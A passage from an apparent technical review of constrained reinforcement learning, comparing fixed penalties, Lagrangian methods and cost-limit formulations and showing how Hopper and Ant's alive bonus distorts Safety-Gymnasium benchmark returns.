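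A fixed penalty can work if the best achievable return rises more and more slowly as cumulative cost increases. Suppose a robot can move at any speed, and its best return at cumulative cost *c* is √*c*. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per unit of cost, the penalised return √*c* − 0.1*c* has its only maximum at *c* = 25. The penalty then leads to the same policy as a cost limit of 25, provided that someone has found the right λ.

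Slater's condition fails in the safety-relevant case where a cost is never negative and its limit is zero, because no policy can stay strictly below the limit. The theorem also assumes that every possible policy is available, but a neural network can represent only some of them. For networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

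Paternain and colleagues admit that commonly used networks may not approximate arbitrary policies closely, because they usually output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot easily represent a policy that passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right the other half, since the mean of those two actions leads straight into the pillar. In a small navigation test with a safe bridge and an unsafe one, the duality gap grew as they made the policy treat larger blocks of squares alike.

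A duality gap can also occur when the designer does not know exactly how the environment behaves and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a worked example in which the gap is positive when a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range, and zero when the range is a single value.

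### When the price keeps moving

A Lagrangian method adjusts the coefficient during training, so no one has to find 0.12 in advance. It can still have trouble with the tie between A and B. If each round of training finds the best policy for the current λ, the agent keeps switching between the two, as Point did between its two routes. Averaged over many rounds, the agent behaves like the even mixture, but a researcher who saves only the final policy gets either A or B.

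*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a robot that has to monitor two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in a neutral zone between them. From the neutral zone it can enter either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the neutral zone. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability meets the requirements exactly.

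No fixed weights make this policy the only optimal one. Suppose a step in the neutral zone is worth 1. If both regions are worth less than 1, the robot does best by returning to the neutral zone on every second step, so it spends too little time in the two regions combined. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the robot stays there forever. If both are worth the same and more than 1, staying in either is optimal. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward.

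Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by giving the policy the current penalty coefficients as an extra input and continuing to update them after training. They prove that the robot then meets its requirements in the long run with probability one, with an average reward close to the best possible. They assume that some policy meets the requirements with room to spare, that the signals are bounded and that the measurements are unbiased. The robot also has to keep measuring its costs for as long as it operates, which an ordinary trained policy doesn't need to do.

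Szepesvári suggests a different solution: updating the policy in small steps and the coefficient much faster. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, the policy settled on the right mixture. When he reversed the speeds, the policy kept swinging between extremes. He notes that almost all papers using two speeds update the policy faster, but he has not seen a complete analysis of his approach.

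### A penalty large enough to forbid

If the limit for the two policies is 0 instead of 25, only B is feasible. Every penalty coefficient above 0.12 leads to B, so the designer no longer has to find an exact value.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculate how large the penalty must be to ensure that an agent never enters certain states. They assume a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. An engineer specifies which states count as violations. Other states are not violations but make one inevitable, such as when a car is too close to a pedestrian and moving too fast to stop. Thomas and colleagues call these states irrecoverable and assume that they lead to a violation within *H\** steps, whatever the agent does.

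They then change the task so that the agent can never leave a violating state and receives a reward of −*C* on every step there. Let the ordinary reward lie between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub>. An agent that takes an unsafe action can at best collect the highest reward for *H\** steps before the penalty begins. Write δ for γ to the power *H\**, the discount over those steps. They carry a share 1 − δ of the total discount weight, which is 1/(1 − γ), and the penalised steps carry the rest, so the agent's return cannot exceed

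$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,r_{\max} - \delta\,C}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe forever, and at worst it receives the lowest reward on every step, for a return of *r*<sub>min</sub>/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for *C* gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

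With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and *H\** = 10, the discount over ten steps is about 0.904, so *C* must exceed 1/0.904 − 1, or about 0.106 per step. This looks small next to a reward of up to 1, but the penalty never stops. Its discounted total is about 10.6 from the moment of the violation, just enough to cancel ten steps of the highest reward. The required penalty grows quickly if violations take longer to arrive:

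| Steps until a violation, *H\** | *C* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1.73 |
| 500 | 151 |

To use the bound, the designer must know the range of the reward, the discount factor, which states are violations, and an upper limit on *H\**, but doesn't need to list the irrecoverable states. *H\** is the hardest of these to know because it depends on how the environment behaves. Thomas and colleagues estimate the range of the reward from the data collected so far and treat the horizon as a setting, choosing 10 steps after trying 5 and 10. A designer who is unsure could choose a very large *C*, which the theory allows, but in their experiments larger penalties made the agent learn its task more slowly.

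The guarantee applies to an optimal policy, which an agent in training does not yet have. To avoid learning from real accidents, Thomas and colleagues train a model of the environment and let the agent practise in it. They prove a version of the guarantee for a model that predicts a set of possible next states, if the set always includes the true one and the agent plans for the worst one. Their working algorithm averages over the predictions instead, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

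The argument depends on determinism. When outcomes involve chance, even a careful action can end in a violation, so a larger penalty also lowers that action's expected return. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to this case, but it requires dividing by a quantity that is negative under their definitions. For rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty satisfies the resulting condition.

The penalty needed also depends on what the agent earns by staying safe. Adding a constant to every reward lowers the bound on the penalty by that constant. If rewards run from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the bound falls to about −0.89, and a violation needs no penalty as long as the agent earns no reward from then on. An alive bonus, a constant reward for each step in which a robot has not fallen, works this way.

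A fall suits the lemma well because it ends the task and follows soon after the robot loses its balance. Thomas and colleagues use falling as the violation in their Hopper and Ant experiments. Safety Gym's hazards don't suit the lemma, since a robot can cross one and carry on. A limit of 25 also permits some crossings, so a penalty high enough to prevent them all would rule out policies that the limit allows.

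## What a cost measures and what a limit permits

The number of crossings a limit of 25 permits depends on how the designer defines cost and adds it up. The designer chooses a cost function, which assigns a number to each step, and a constraint function, which combines those numbers into one figure for the whole policy, such as its average cumulative cost. The designer also sets the cost limit, which is the highest acceptable value of that figure.

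### Counting violations or measuring them

An indicator cost is 1 on a step with a violation and 0 otherwise. A hinge cost is 0 up to a threshold and then grows with the distance past it. Tomilin and colleagues use both kinds in CRAX, which has five types of constraint. In the table, *w* is a fixed weight that can differ between rows and tasks, and δ sets the scale for height.

| Type | What carries a cost | Cost on one step |
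|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Touching a solid obstacle | *w* for each obstacle |
| Hazard | Entering a round zone of radius *r* | *w* · max(0, 1 − *x*/*r*), where *x* is the distance to the centre |
| Hazard | Entering a square zone | *w* |
| Velocity | Moving faster than a speed limit | *w* |
| Height | Rising above a height *h*<sub>max</sub> | *w* · max(0, *h* − *h*<sub>max</sub>)/δ |
| Contact | Putting a restricted foot on the floor | *w* for each foot |
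| Boundary | Leaving the permitted region | *w* |

The Pathway task uses a steeper version of the round-zone cost. A two-legged walker has to step around zones on its path, and the cost is the square of how deep its foot lands in a zone. The cost is a quarter of the maximum when the foot lands halfway to the centre, and a hundredth when it lands a tenth of the way in.

The shape of the cost can change which policy looks safer. At the easiest level, CRAX's humanoid has a speed limit of 1.41 metres per second. Suppose that runner A exceeds it by 0.1 on 100 steps of an episode, while runner B exceeds it by 1 on 10 steps. With a weight of 1, their cumulative costs are:

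| Cost function | Runner A | Runner B |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 100 | 10 |
| Hinge | 10 | 10 |
| Squared excess | 1 | 10 |

Under a limit of 25, the indicator rules out runner A, and the other two cost functions allow both runners. The indicator is the right measure if harm depends on how often the robot speeds, but the squared excess is a closer measure of harm if a collision at high speed is far worse than one at low speed. CRAX's velocity tasks use the indicator by default and offer the hinge as an option.

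A limit on an indicator cost limits how often something happens, which is the advantage Roy and colleagues relied on. A hinge cost can't be read that way, but it falls as the agent gets closer to meeting the constraint. On CRAX's easiest Height task, the humanoid must keep its centre of mass below 1.30 metres. If it crouches from 1.50 to 1.40 metres, its hinge cost halves, whereas an indicator cost would stay at 1 until it got below 1.30 metres.

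With a graded cost, the limit means little without the weights, because doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the limit. Tomilin and colleagues keep the limit at 25 on all eight tasks, but the tasks aren't equally strict. At the easiest level of Height and Pathway, which both have graded costs, even an algorithm that ignores costs ends up within the limit.

### One cost or several

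Most tasks can go wrong in more than one way. Ray and colleagues nevertheless set a single limit on Safety Gym's aggregate cost, and CRAX also sums everything into one cost per task.

A designer might use Safety Gym's hazards to represent wet floor and its gremlins, which are moving objects, to represent pedestrians. One policy spends 20 steps per episode on wet floor and 2 in contact with pedestrians, and a second policy reverses those numbers. If no step involves both, each policy has a merged cost of 22 and satisfies a limit of 25. Only the first policy would satisfy separate limits of 23 for wet floor and 2 for pedestrians.

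Merging costs therefore brings back part of the problem that designers separated cost from reward to avoid. They no longer have to weigh a collision against task reward, but they do weigh it against a wet floor. An unweighted aggregate counts the two equally, and counting them differently requires someone to choose weights.

Safety Gym's aggregate indicator counts simultaneous violations as one. A robot already standing in a hazard therefore incurs no extra cost for hitting a vase, so while it is there, training gives it no incentive to avoid the vase. The aggregate cost can also never exceed the sum of the separate costs. Meeting separate limits that add up to 25 therefore guarantees an aggregate cost of at most 25, but meeting an aggregate limit of 25 guarantees only that each separate cost is at most 25.

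*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots than Safety Gym, defines the problem with several cost functions, each with its own limit. This is more informative but makes training harder, since a Lagrangian method has to find the right penalty coefficient for every limit at once. Even when training uses the merged cost, it seems worth reporting the separate costs, which Safety Gym already provides.

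### What an average of 25 allows

Take episodes of 1,000 steps, an indicator cost and a limit of 25 on the average cumulative cost. A policy that has no violations in 39 episodes and violates the constraint on every step of the fortieth has an average cost of

$$\frac{39 \times 0 + 1 \times 1000}{40} = 25$$

and complies. This could happen in a suite with random layouts if the policy copes with 39 layouts out of 40 and gets stuck inside a hazard in the last.

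If episode costs are never negative and average at most 25, the share of episodes with a cost of *C* or more is at most 25/*C*. A policy that meets this limit can therefore have a cost of at least 100 in up to a quarter of its episodes, or at least 1,000 in up to one in forty.

A second policy violates the constraint on exactly 25 steps of every episode, at random moments, so it has the same average cost and also complies. Which policy is safer depends on the harm. For wear on a motor, the two are probably equivalent. If each violation is a near miss with a pedestrian, the second policy puts people at risk in every episode, while the first does so throughout one episode in forty.

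### Other kinds of limit

The average is only one possible constraint function. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) review seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Some are closely related. For example, a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states is a limit on expected cumulative cost when the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Ray and colleagues also mention conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%.

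The table applies the main types to the two policies, with the first labeled erratic and the second steady. All the numerical limits except 25 are invented for the comparison.

| Type of limit | Requirement | Erratic policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | Average of at most 25 per episode | 25, complies | 25, complies |
| Expected cost per step | Average of at most 0.025 at each step | 0.025, complies | 0.025, complies |
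| Chance of any violation | At most 5% of episodes | 2.5%, complies | 100%, fails |
| Chance of a costly episode | Cost of 100 or more in at most 1% of episodes | 2.5%, fails | 0%, complies |
| Conditional value at risk | Average of at most 100 over the worst 5% of episodes | 500, fails | 25, complies |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | At most 25 in every episode | 1,000, fails | 25, complies |
| Almost-sure cost per step | No violation at any step | Fails | Fails |

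"Almost sure" means with probability one. The figure of 500 is the average cost of the worst 5% of 40 episodes, which is two episodes with costs of 1,000 and 0.

The per-step limit in the second row is less strict than it may sound, because the cost at each step is still averaged over episodes. At any given step, the erratic policy violates the constraint in one episode out of forty. Ray and colleagues mention a stricter version that limits the expected cost in each state instead of at each time. If standing in a hazard always has a cost of 1, any limit below 1 rules out entering the hazard.

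Per-step limits can also vary over time. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that changes during a drive. They associate almost-sure limits on every step with work on planetary exploration and medical treatment, where researchers try to prevent violations even during learning.

The third and fourth rows are both chance constraints, but each permits the policy that the other rules out. A designer who wants most episodes to have zero cost should prefer the erratic policy, and one who wants to avoid episodes with very high cost should prefer the steady one. A limit on expected cumulative cost cannot express either preference.

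According to Wachi and colleagues, a limit on the chance of any violation is quite challenging to solve directly. One workaround uses the inequality

$$\Pr(\text{any violation}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}]$$

which holds because every episode with a violation contributes at least 1 to the count. To keep the chance below 5%, it is enough to keep the expected number below 0.05. This is 500 times stricter than a limit of 25, and it can reject good policies. The erratic policy violates the constraint in only 2.5% of episodes, but its expected count is 25. In the other direction, a limit of 25 gives no guarantee about the chance of a violation, since no probability exceeds 1 anyway.

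Expected cumulative cost is popular largely because it is convenient. It has the same form as the expected return, so when both use the same discount factor,

$$J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$$

and a Lagrangian method can give the merged signal on the left to an ordinary learning algorithm. The chance of at least one violation does not split into a sum over steps in this way. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls limits on individual steps some of the most common in real applications and some of the most challenging in the field.

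GUARD includes algorithms for such limits. One of them, the safety layer, checks each action the policy proposes and, if its predicted cost is over the limit, replaces it with the nearest action whose predicted cost is within the limit. A simple learned model predicts the cost, so an action can still exceed the limit when the prediction is wrong.

### Who chooses, and what the suites use

Ray and colleagues leave both the limit and the constraint function out of Safety Gym, and they treat the constraint function as part of the algorithm. Leaving out the limit makes sense because a simulator can record that a robot touched a vase, but how many touches are tolerable depends on where someone plans to use the robot. Leaving both open also lets researchers study any row of the table in the same environments.

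Treating the constraint function as part of the algorithm is harder to defend. The choice between an average and a worst case determines whether the erratic or the steady policy is acceptable, which is a judgement about harm. The person who sets the limit should make that choice, even if it makes training harder.

The major suites use the formulation in the first row, a limit on expected cumulative cost. Ray and colleagues used it in their own Safety Gym experiments. Tomilin and colleagues use it in CRAX and report that Safety-Gymnasium, Safe-Control-Gym (for controlling simple systems such as small drones) and SafeOR-Gym (for operations research problems) do too. GUARD's formal definition also limits expected cumulative cost, separately for each cost function. Tomilin and colleagues say that CRAX can be extended to other formulations, but list its exclusive use of this one as a limitation.

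Even within this formulation, the constraint a benchmark defines can differ from the one it measures. CRAX's formal definition discounts costs and requires the expected cost to be within the limit from every starting state, but its evaluation adds up undiscounted costs and averages them over 128 episodes. Suppose the erratic policy's bad episodes all come from one starting layout. Its average cost of 25 equals the limit in the evaluation, but its discounted cost from that layout is about 100 when γ is 0.99, so the policy violates the constraint as defined.

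### Aiming for zero

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) reject positive cost limits for safety-critical tasks and require that the probability of any violation be zero. They accept positive limits for what they call soft constraints, such as battery use or wear, where some cost is normal. But they see no meaningful "acceptable" amount of catastrophic failure, and they think a limit such as 25 confuses the problem statement with a setting for tuning the algorithm.

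When the limit is zero and costs are never negative, the expected, chance and almost-sure versions of the limit all allow the same policies, because the average cost can be zero only if practically every episode has a cost of zero. Algorithms designed for expected cost can therefore work on the strict problem without modification.

Lagrangian methods and CPO tend to perform badly with a limit of zero. In a Lagrangian method, the penalty coefficient can then only rise, so the result depends heavily on its initial value. When no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO uses the whole update to reduce cost. Wagner and colleagues show how this can fail in a two-state example where the best policy enters the second state and acts safely there. Until the agent always acts safely in that state, entering it more often raises the expected cost, so CPO's updates never make the agent more likely to enter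 than it was at the start. Its return therefore stays below the best possible.

At each update, SB-TRPO calculates the largest cost reduction available close to the current policy and requires only a fixed fraction of it, 75% in the main experiments. An update that meets this requirement can also be chosen to increase reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost and, among policies with that cost, the highest return.

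Their results on Safety-Gymnasium show that average cost is a poor guide to the safety of individual episodes. On the hardest Goal task with the Point robot, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 18, which would satisfy the usual limit of 25, but only 68% of its episodes were free of violations. A Lagrangian method had almost the same average cost, 17, and 79% of its episodes were free of violations, but it barely made progress on the task. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, even though the target for all of them was zero cost.

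Zero is a weaker pass mark when every known method fails it, because it then cannot separate a policy with violations in a tenth of its episodes from one with violations in all of them. If the environment involves enough chance, zero cost may be impossible for any policy. SB-TRPO then still aims for the lowest achievable cost, but this is a different problem, in which any reduction in cost, however small, outweighs any amount of reward. Wagner and colleagues are nevertheless right that a collision with a person should not count against the same budget of 25 as a scuffed floor. They also report the share of episodes without violations, which is useful whatever the limit.

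### The probability of staying safe

When perfect safety is out of reach, a designer can put a limit on the probability of remaining safe. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, treat the first violation as a permanent failure, after which nothing the robot does can make the episode safe again. Let $Z(t, x)$ be the probability that a robot starting in state *x* has had no violation by step *t*. Then

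$$Z(t+1, x) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z(t, x')\big]$$

where $x'$ is the next state, and $Z$ is zero once a failure has occurred. In words, the chance of surviving *t* + 1 steps is the average chance of surviving *t* more steps from wherever the robot goes next.

The difficulty is choosing *t*. Over an unlimited time, even a careful robot will usually fail eventually if there is any randomness, so the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero for every policy and cannot be used to compare them. Jang and colleagues look at how quickly the probability falls instead. Under some technical conditions, after many steps it is approximately

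$$Z(t, x) \approx \varphi(x)\,\kappa^{t}$$

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the policy, and φ(*x*) measures how safe the starting state is compared with others. Among robots that have survived for a long time, κ is the fraction that also survive the next step. In mathematical terms, κ is the dominant eigenvalue of the operation that turns $Z$ at one step into $Z$ at the next, which explains the method's name.

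The constraint sets a minimum for κ, which must be very close to 1 because episodes are long. Ignoring the effect of the starting state, a κ of 0.999 gives a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. At 0.9999 the chance is 90%, and at 0.99999 it is 99%.

Suppose a policy has an independent 2.5% chance of a violation at each step of a 1,000-step episode. It averages 25 violations per episode, which meets the usual limit, but its κ is 0.975 and its chance of finishing an episode without a violation is about one in a hundred billion.

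To train a policy, Jang and colleagues learn κ together with a score for the safety of each action in each state. They require the expected score after each step to be at least κ<sub>0</sub> times the current score, where κ<sub>0</sub> is the designer's limit. This replaces one condition on the whole policy with many local conditions that the algorithm can check on recorded data. They acknowledge that the score may be too optimistic early in training and that the method needs examples of failure.

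A survival probability suits events that end the task, such as a fall or a crash. It suits Safety Gym's hazards less well, because it treats a robot that clips the edge of a circle once the same as one that stays inside for the rest of the episode. It also ignores severity, so Jang and colleagues suggest extending the method to conditional value at risk. They tested the method on modified versions of standard Gym tasks, including Hopper, Ant and LunarLander, in which the reward covers only the task and a separate safety constraint defines failure.

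## Hopper and Ant: removing the alive bonus and adding constraints

Jang and colleagues had to change the rewards of Hopper and Ant before testing a separate safety constraint on them, because the standard versions already reward the robots for not falling. Hopper is a torso on a single jointed leg, and three motors move it within a vertical plane. Ant has a torso, four legs and eight motors. Both come from Gym and are now part of its successor, Gymnasium. Researchers mostly use them to test whether an algorithm can learn to move a body forwards, a task that usually doesn't involve safety.

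A designer can separate safety from the task by removing the existing safety term from the reward and counting falls instead, or by leaving the reward unchanged and adding a constraint on something it does not cover, such as speeding. Researchers have done both, and the resulting problems are quite different.

### The standard rewards

With the default settings of version 5 in Gymnasium, the rewards for one step are

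$$r_{\text{Hopper}} = v_x + 1 - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

$$r_{\text{Ant}} = v_x + 1 - 0.5\,\lVert a\rVert^2 - 0.0005\,\lVert F\rVert^2$$

$v_x$ is the forward speed in metres per second, and *a* is the list of motor commands, each between −1 and 1. *F* lists the contact forces on Ant's body, which the simulator clips to the same range. The double bars with a 2 stand for the sum of the squares. The 1 is the alive bonus, which the robot receives only while its posture stays within what Gymnasium calls the healthy range.

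| | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Torso height (metres) | At least 0.7 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Torso tilt | Within 0.2 radians of upright, about 11 degrees | No limit |
| Other readings | Between −100 and 100 | Finite |

By default, an episode ends as soon as the robot leaves the healthy range, and otherwise after 1,000 steps.

The terms differ greatly in size, and they don't all describe the task.

| Term | Largest size per step | What it expresses |
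|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | No fixed maximum | The task |
| Alive bonus | 1 | Mostly safety |
| Control cost | 0.003 for Hopper, 4 for Ant | Economy of effort |
| Contact cost | About 0.04, Ant only | Some safety, some economy |

The "costs" in this table are deducted from the reward and have no separate limit, unlike the costs in a constrained Markov decision process.

Hopper's control cost is negligible, adding up to 3 over an episode at full power, against an alive bonus of 1,000. Ant's control cost matters much more, since using all eight motors at full power incurs a penalty of four times the alive bonus on every step. Ant's contact cost is harder to classify, because hard impacts can damage a robot but every footstep also involves contact. The contact cost is small, so its classification is fairly unimportant. Version 4 omits it by default, so returns from the two versions are not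 strictly comparable.

The alive bonus promotes safety and also guides the robot towards its task, because a Hopper lying on the floor cannot hop. But it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. The following figures are invented and leave out the control cost.

| Hopper's behaviour | Return with the bonus | Return without it | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
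| Moves at 0.5 m/s for 1,000 steps | 1,500 | 500 | 0 |
| Moves at 2 m/s and falls after 300 steps | 900 | 600 | 1 |

The slow Hopper scores highest with the alive bonus, and the fast one scores lowest. Removing the bonus moves the fast Hopper to first place, although it falls. A constraint against falling would make the slow Hopper rank first again, and the designer could then see separately how well each robot moves and how often it falls.

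However, the healthy range is only a rough measure of harm. A Hopper that leans 12 degrees counts as having fallen even if it could have recovered, and so does an Ant that jumps until its torso is more than a metre up. Using this range as a safety constraint means keeping thresholds that were chosen for a task about learning to move.

### Counting falls instead of rewarding survival

Thomas and colleagues removed the alive bonus from Hopper, Ant and a humanoid robot so that the reward would no longer implicitly include safety. They rewarded forward movement, with a small penalty for large motor commands. They kept the usual rule for ending an episode and counted each fall as a safety violation. They also used HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose standard reward has no alive bonus, and added a rule that its head must not touch the ground.

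To see how the reward affected safety, they trained three versions of one algorithm, MBPO, which learns a model of the environment and practises in it:

- Plain MBPO had neither an alive bonus nor a penalty for falling.
- MBPO with the bonus restored learned from the standard kind of reward.
- SMBPO, their own method, had no bonus but subtracted a penalty for falling, with the size set by their lemma.

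They ran each version with five random seeds and plotted return against the total number of violations during training. Plain MBPO learned roughly as efficiently as SMBPO but fell more often. They do not state in the text how much of this difference disappeared when they restored the bonus, and they give the results as curves rather than numbers.

The comparison is still informative, because a short calculation shows what the three versions have in common. Suppose a robot falls at step *T* and receives nothing afterwards. With an alive bonus *b*, and ignoring the limit of 1,000 steps, its discounted return is

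$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t (r_t+b) \;=\; \frac{b}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t \;-\; \gamma^T\frac{b}{1-\gamma}\Big]$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The bracket is the return of a robot that has no bonus but loses *b* on every step after it falls, forever. An alive bonus of 1 therefore gives the same best policy as a penalty of 1 per step after a fall. At γ = 0.99, losing the bonus or incurring the penalty lowers the return from the moment of the fall by 100.

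On Hopper and Ant, plain MBPO penalises a fall by 0, MBPO with the alive bonus by 1, and SMBPO by an amount that depends on the range of rewards observed so far. If Hopper's rewards ran from 0 to 3, the lemma would require a penalty of just over 0.32, which is less than the standard bonus's penalty of 1. If they ran from −1 to 3, it would require about 1.42. All three versions learn from a single merged reward.

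This experiment therefore separates safety from reward in the task definition and the scoring. Every algorithm is given the same task, without the alive bonus, and its safety is measured the same way, by counting falls. SMBPO then combines the reward and the safety cost into one signal for training. That is a good use of a separate cost, but it isn't evidence that an agent learns better from two signals than from one.

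Thomas and colleagues also compared SMBPO with four model-free methods, which learn without building a model of the environment. These methods treat the risk of falling separately, and two use Lagrangian methods to limit it. SMBPO achieved a similar or better return with a fraction of the violations. But an agent that practises in a learned model needs less real experience, so it has fewer chances to fall while learning. This could explain much of the result, whatever form the safety signal takes.

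Thomas and colleagues chose the risk limits for the model-free methods by tuning, not from a safety requirement set beforehand. Following the procedure of an earlier paper, they tried limits of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with one of the methods, chose 0.3 for Hopper and 0.2 for Ant, and used the same values for the rest. They also tuned the discount on future risk and chose 0.6 for both robots. With that discount, a fall five steps ahead counts only about 8% as much as an immediate one, so the estimated risk mostly concerns falls that are about to happen. A limit of 0.3 on this risk does not mean that the robot may fall in 30% of episodes, and a designer would struggle to say what chance of falling it permits.

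RCPO, one of the four, reduces the reward by a penalty based on estimated risk. The tuned penalty weight was 10 for Hopper and 1 for Ant, although the violation is a fall in both tasks. This is modest support for Ray and colleagues' complaint that a designer can't work out a penalty from the safety requirement alone, since Thomas and colleagues tried only four weights (1, 10, 100 and 1,000).

### Adding a speed limit

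Ji and colleagues took the other approach in Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks. The robot still earns more by moving faster, but it incurs an indicator cost on every step in which its speed *v* is above a limit. For a robot that moves along a line, such as Hopper, *v* is the absolute value of its forward speed, so going too fast backwards would also incur a cost. For one that moves on a plane, such as Ant, it is

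$$v = \sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}$$

which includes sideways movement. Ant's reward counts only its forward speed. An Ant that runs at 45 degrees to the forward direction uses up the whole speed limit but gets only about 71% of the reward for speed that it would get by running straight. The cost therefore gives it an extra reason to keep to a straight line.

The speed limit is a new constraint. The standard versions of Hopper and Ant discourage high speed only through the risk of falling and, for Ant, the control cost. A designer can add a speed limit without working out which parts of the old reward concern safety, and results stay closer to those from ordinary reinforcement learning. But the old safety term then remains in the reward.

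Safety-Gymnasium's Hopper appears to keep the alive bonus and to have a speed limit of about 0.74 metres per second. If so, a Hopper that stays just below the limit for 1,000 steps earns

$$1000 \times (0.74 + 1) = 1740$$

less a control cost of at most 3. Of this, 1,000 is the alive bonus, so most of a nearly perfect score is for staying upright. The usual cost limit of 25 lets it speed on 25 steps, but that is worth little. If it moved at 2 metres per second on those steps, its return would rise by about 32.

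The published results fit this calculation well. Ji and colleagues tested PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, and eight constrained algorithms with a cost limit of 25. All eight stayed within the limit on both robots. The table shows results for PPO and four of the eight.

| Algorithm | Hopper return | Hopper cost | Ant return | Ant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 2,378 | 543 | 5,900 | 944 |
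| PPO-Lag, a Lagrangian version of PPO | 1,348 | 22 | 3,222 | 5 |
| CPO | 1,713 | 12 | 3,117 | 14 |
| FOCOPS | 1,539 | 7 | 3,291 | 15 |
| CUP | 1,716 | 5 | 3,297 | 24 |

CUP had the highest Hopper return of the eight, 1,716, just under the calculated 1,740. In the multi-agent version of the suite, where separate agents control different parts of one robot, the Lagrangian algorithm MAPPO-Lag had a return of 1,002 on Hopper with a cost of 0. A Hopper that stood almost still for the whole episode would get the same score. Other behaviour could also produce that total, but the close match suggests that the robot barely moved.

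### What the remaining bonus does to the scores

Leaving the alive bonus in the reward makes poor performance look better than it is. An agent that stood still for a whole episode would satisfy any speed limit and earn about 1,000, which is 58% of CUP's return and 42% of unconstrained PPO's. A reader who saw the 42% figure would probably not guess that the agent had not moved.

The bonus also makes differences between algorithms look smaller than they are. CUP's return on Hopper is 27% higher than PPO-Lag's, but if both robots stayed up for all 1,000 steps, CUP's averaged about 0.72 metres per second and PPO-Lag's about 0.35, so CUP's moved about twice as fast.

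But PPO-Lag's Hopper may not have stayed up. If it had moved at 0.74 metres per second and fallen after 775 steps, its return would also have been about 1,348. We can't tell a slow robot from one that fell by looking at the return, or at the cost, because the velocity tasks add cost only for speeding. A fall affects the score only by ending the episode, which cuts off both later reward and later chances to speed.

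Some Hoppers in the published results seem to have fallen. In the multi-agent version, the MACPO algorithm had an average return of 461. With a bonus of 1 per step, a Hopper that moves forwards and stays up for the whole episode earns more than 1,000, so MACPO's Hopper must usually have fallen well before the end, unless it somehow spent much of its time going backwards. Its cost of 26 was just over the limit and came entirely from speeding.

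Ji and colleagues also compared their own implementations of several algorithms with older ones, giving each return as a fraction of PPO's. On this scale, a Hopper that stands still scores about 0.42. Five of the six results from older implementations of the algorithms were below that:

| Older implementation | Return relative to PPO | Cost relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, Safety Starter Agents | 0.35 | 0.93 |
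| CPO, RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| TRPO-Lag, Safety Starter Agents | 0.41 | 1.11 |
| TRPO-Lag, RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| PPO-Lag, Safety Starter Agents | 0.29 | 1.20 |

Three of these five satisfied the cost limit. If the bonus is in the reward, those three probably fell early in many episodes. The benchmark still classes them as safe because they rarely exceeded the speed limit, although most people would expect a safe walking robot to be able to stay upright.

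The bonus also makes it hard to compare robots. HalfCheetah's standard reward has no alive bonus, so its return is mostly forward speed. The next table shows the best compliant algorithm's return as a share of PPO's on each robot, before and after subtracting 1,000 from the Hopper and Ant returns.

| Robot | Share of PPO's return kept | Share after removing the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 72% | 52% |
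| Ant | 56% | 47% |
| HalfCheetah | 48% | 48% |

Without the alive bonus, the speed limit reduces reward by a similar proportion for all three robots. With the bonus included, it seems to reduce HalfCheetah's reward far more than Hopper's. The correction assumes that every robot stayed up for the full episode. If PPO's Hopper sometimes fell, it received less than 1,000 from the bonus, and the corrected share for Hopper should be lower.

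A benchmark could avoid most of this by reporting average speed and the number of falls alongside return and cost. Because this leaves the reward unchanged, old results would remain comparable. Removing the bonus would be cleaner, but the designer would also have to add falling to the constraint, since the velocity task would otherwise have no direct protection against falls.

### Where the speed limit comes from

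Based on the corrected shares, Safety-Gymnasium's speed limits seem to be roughly half the speed an unconstrained agent reaches. CRAX (Tomilin et al.) similarly sets each robot's limit relative to the speed of an unconstrained agent with the same body.

Scaling the limit to the robot guarantees that it is binding, meaning that the best unconstrained policy would exceed it. Tomilin and colleagues want a binding limit so that the agent has to give up some reward to satisfy the constraint. Scaling also makes the task possible for robots as different as Hopper and Ant.

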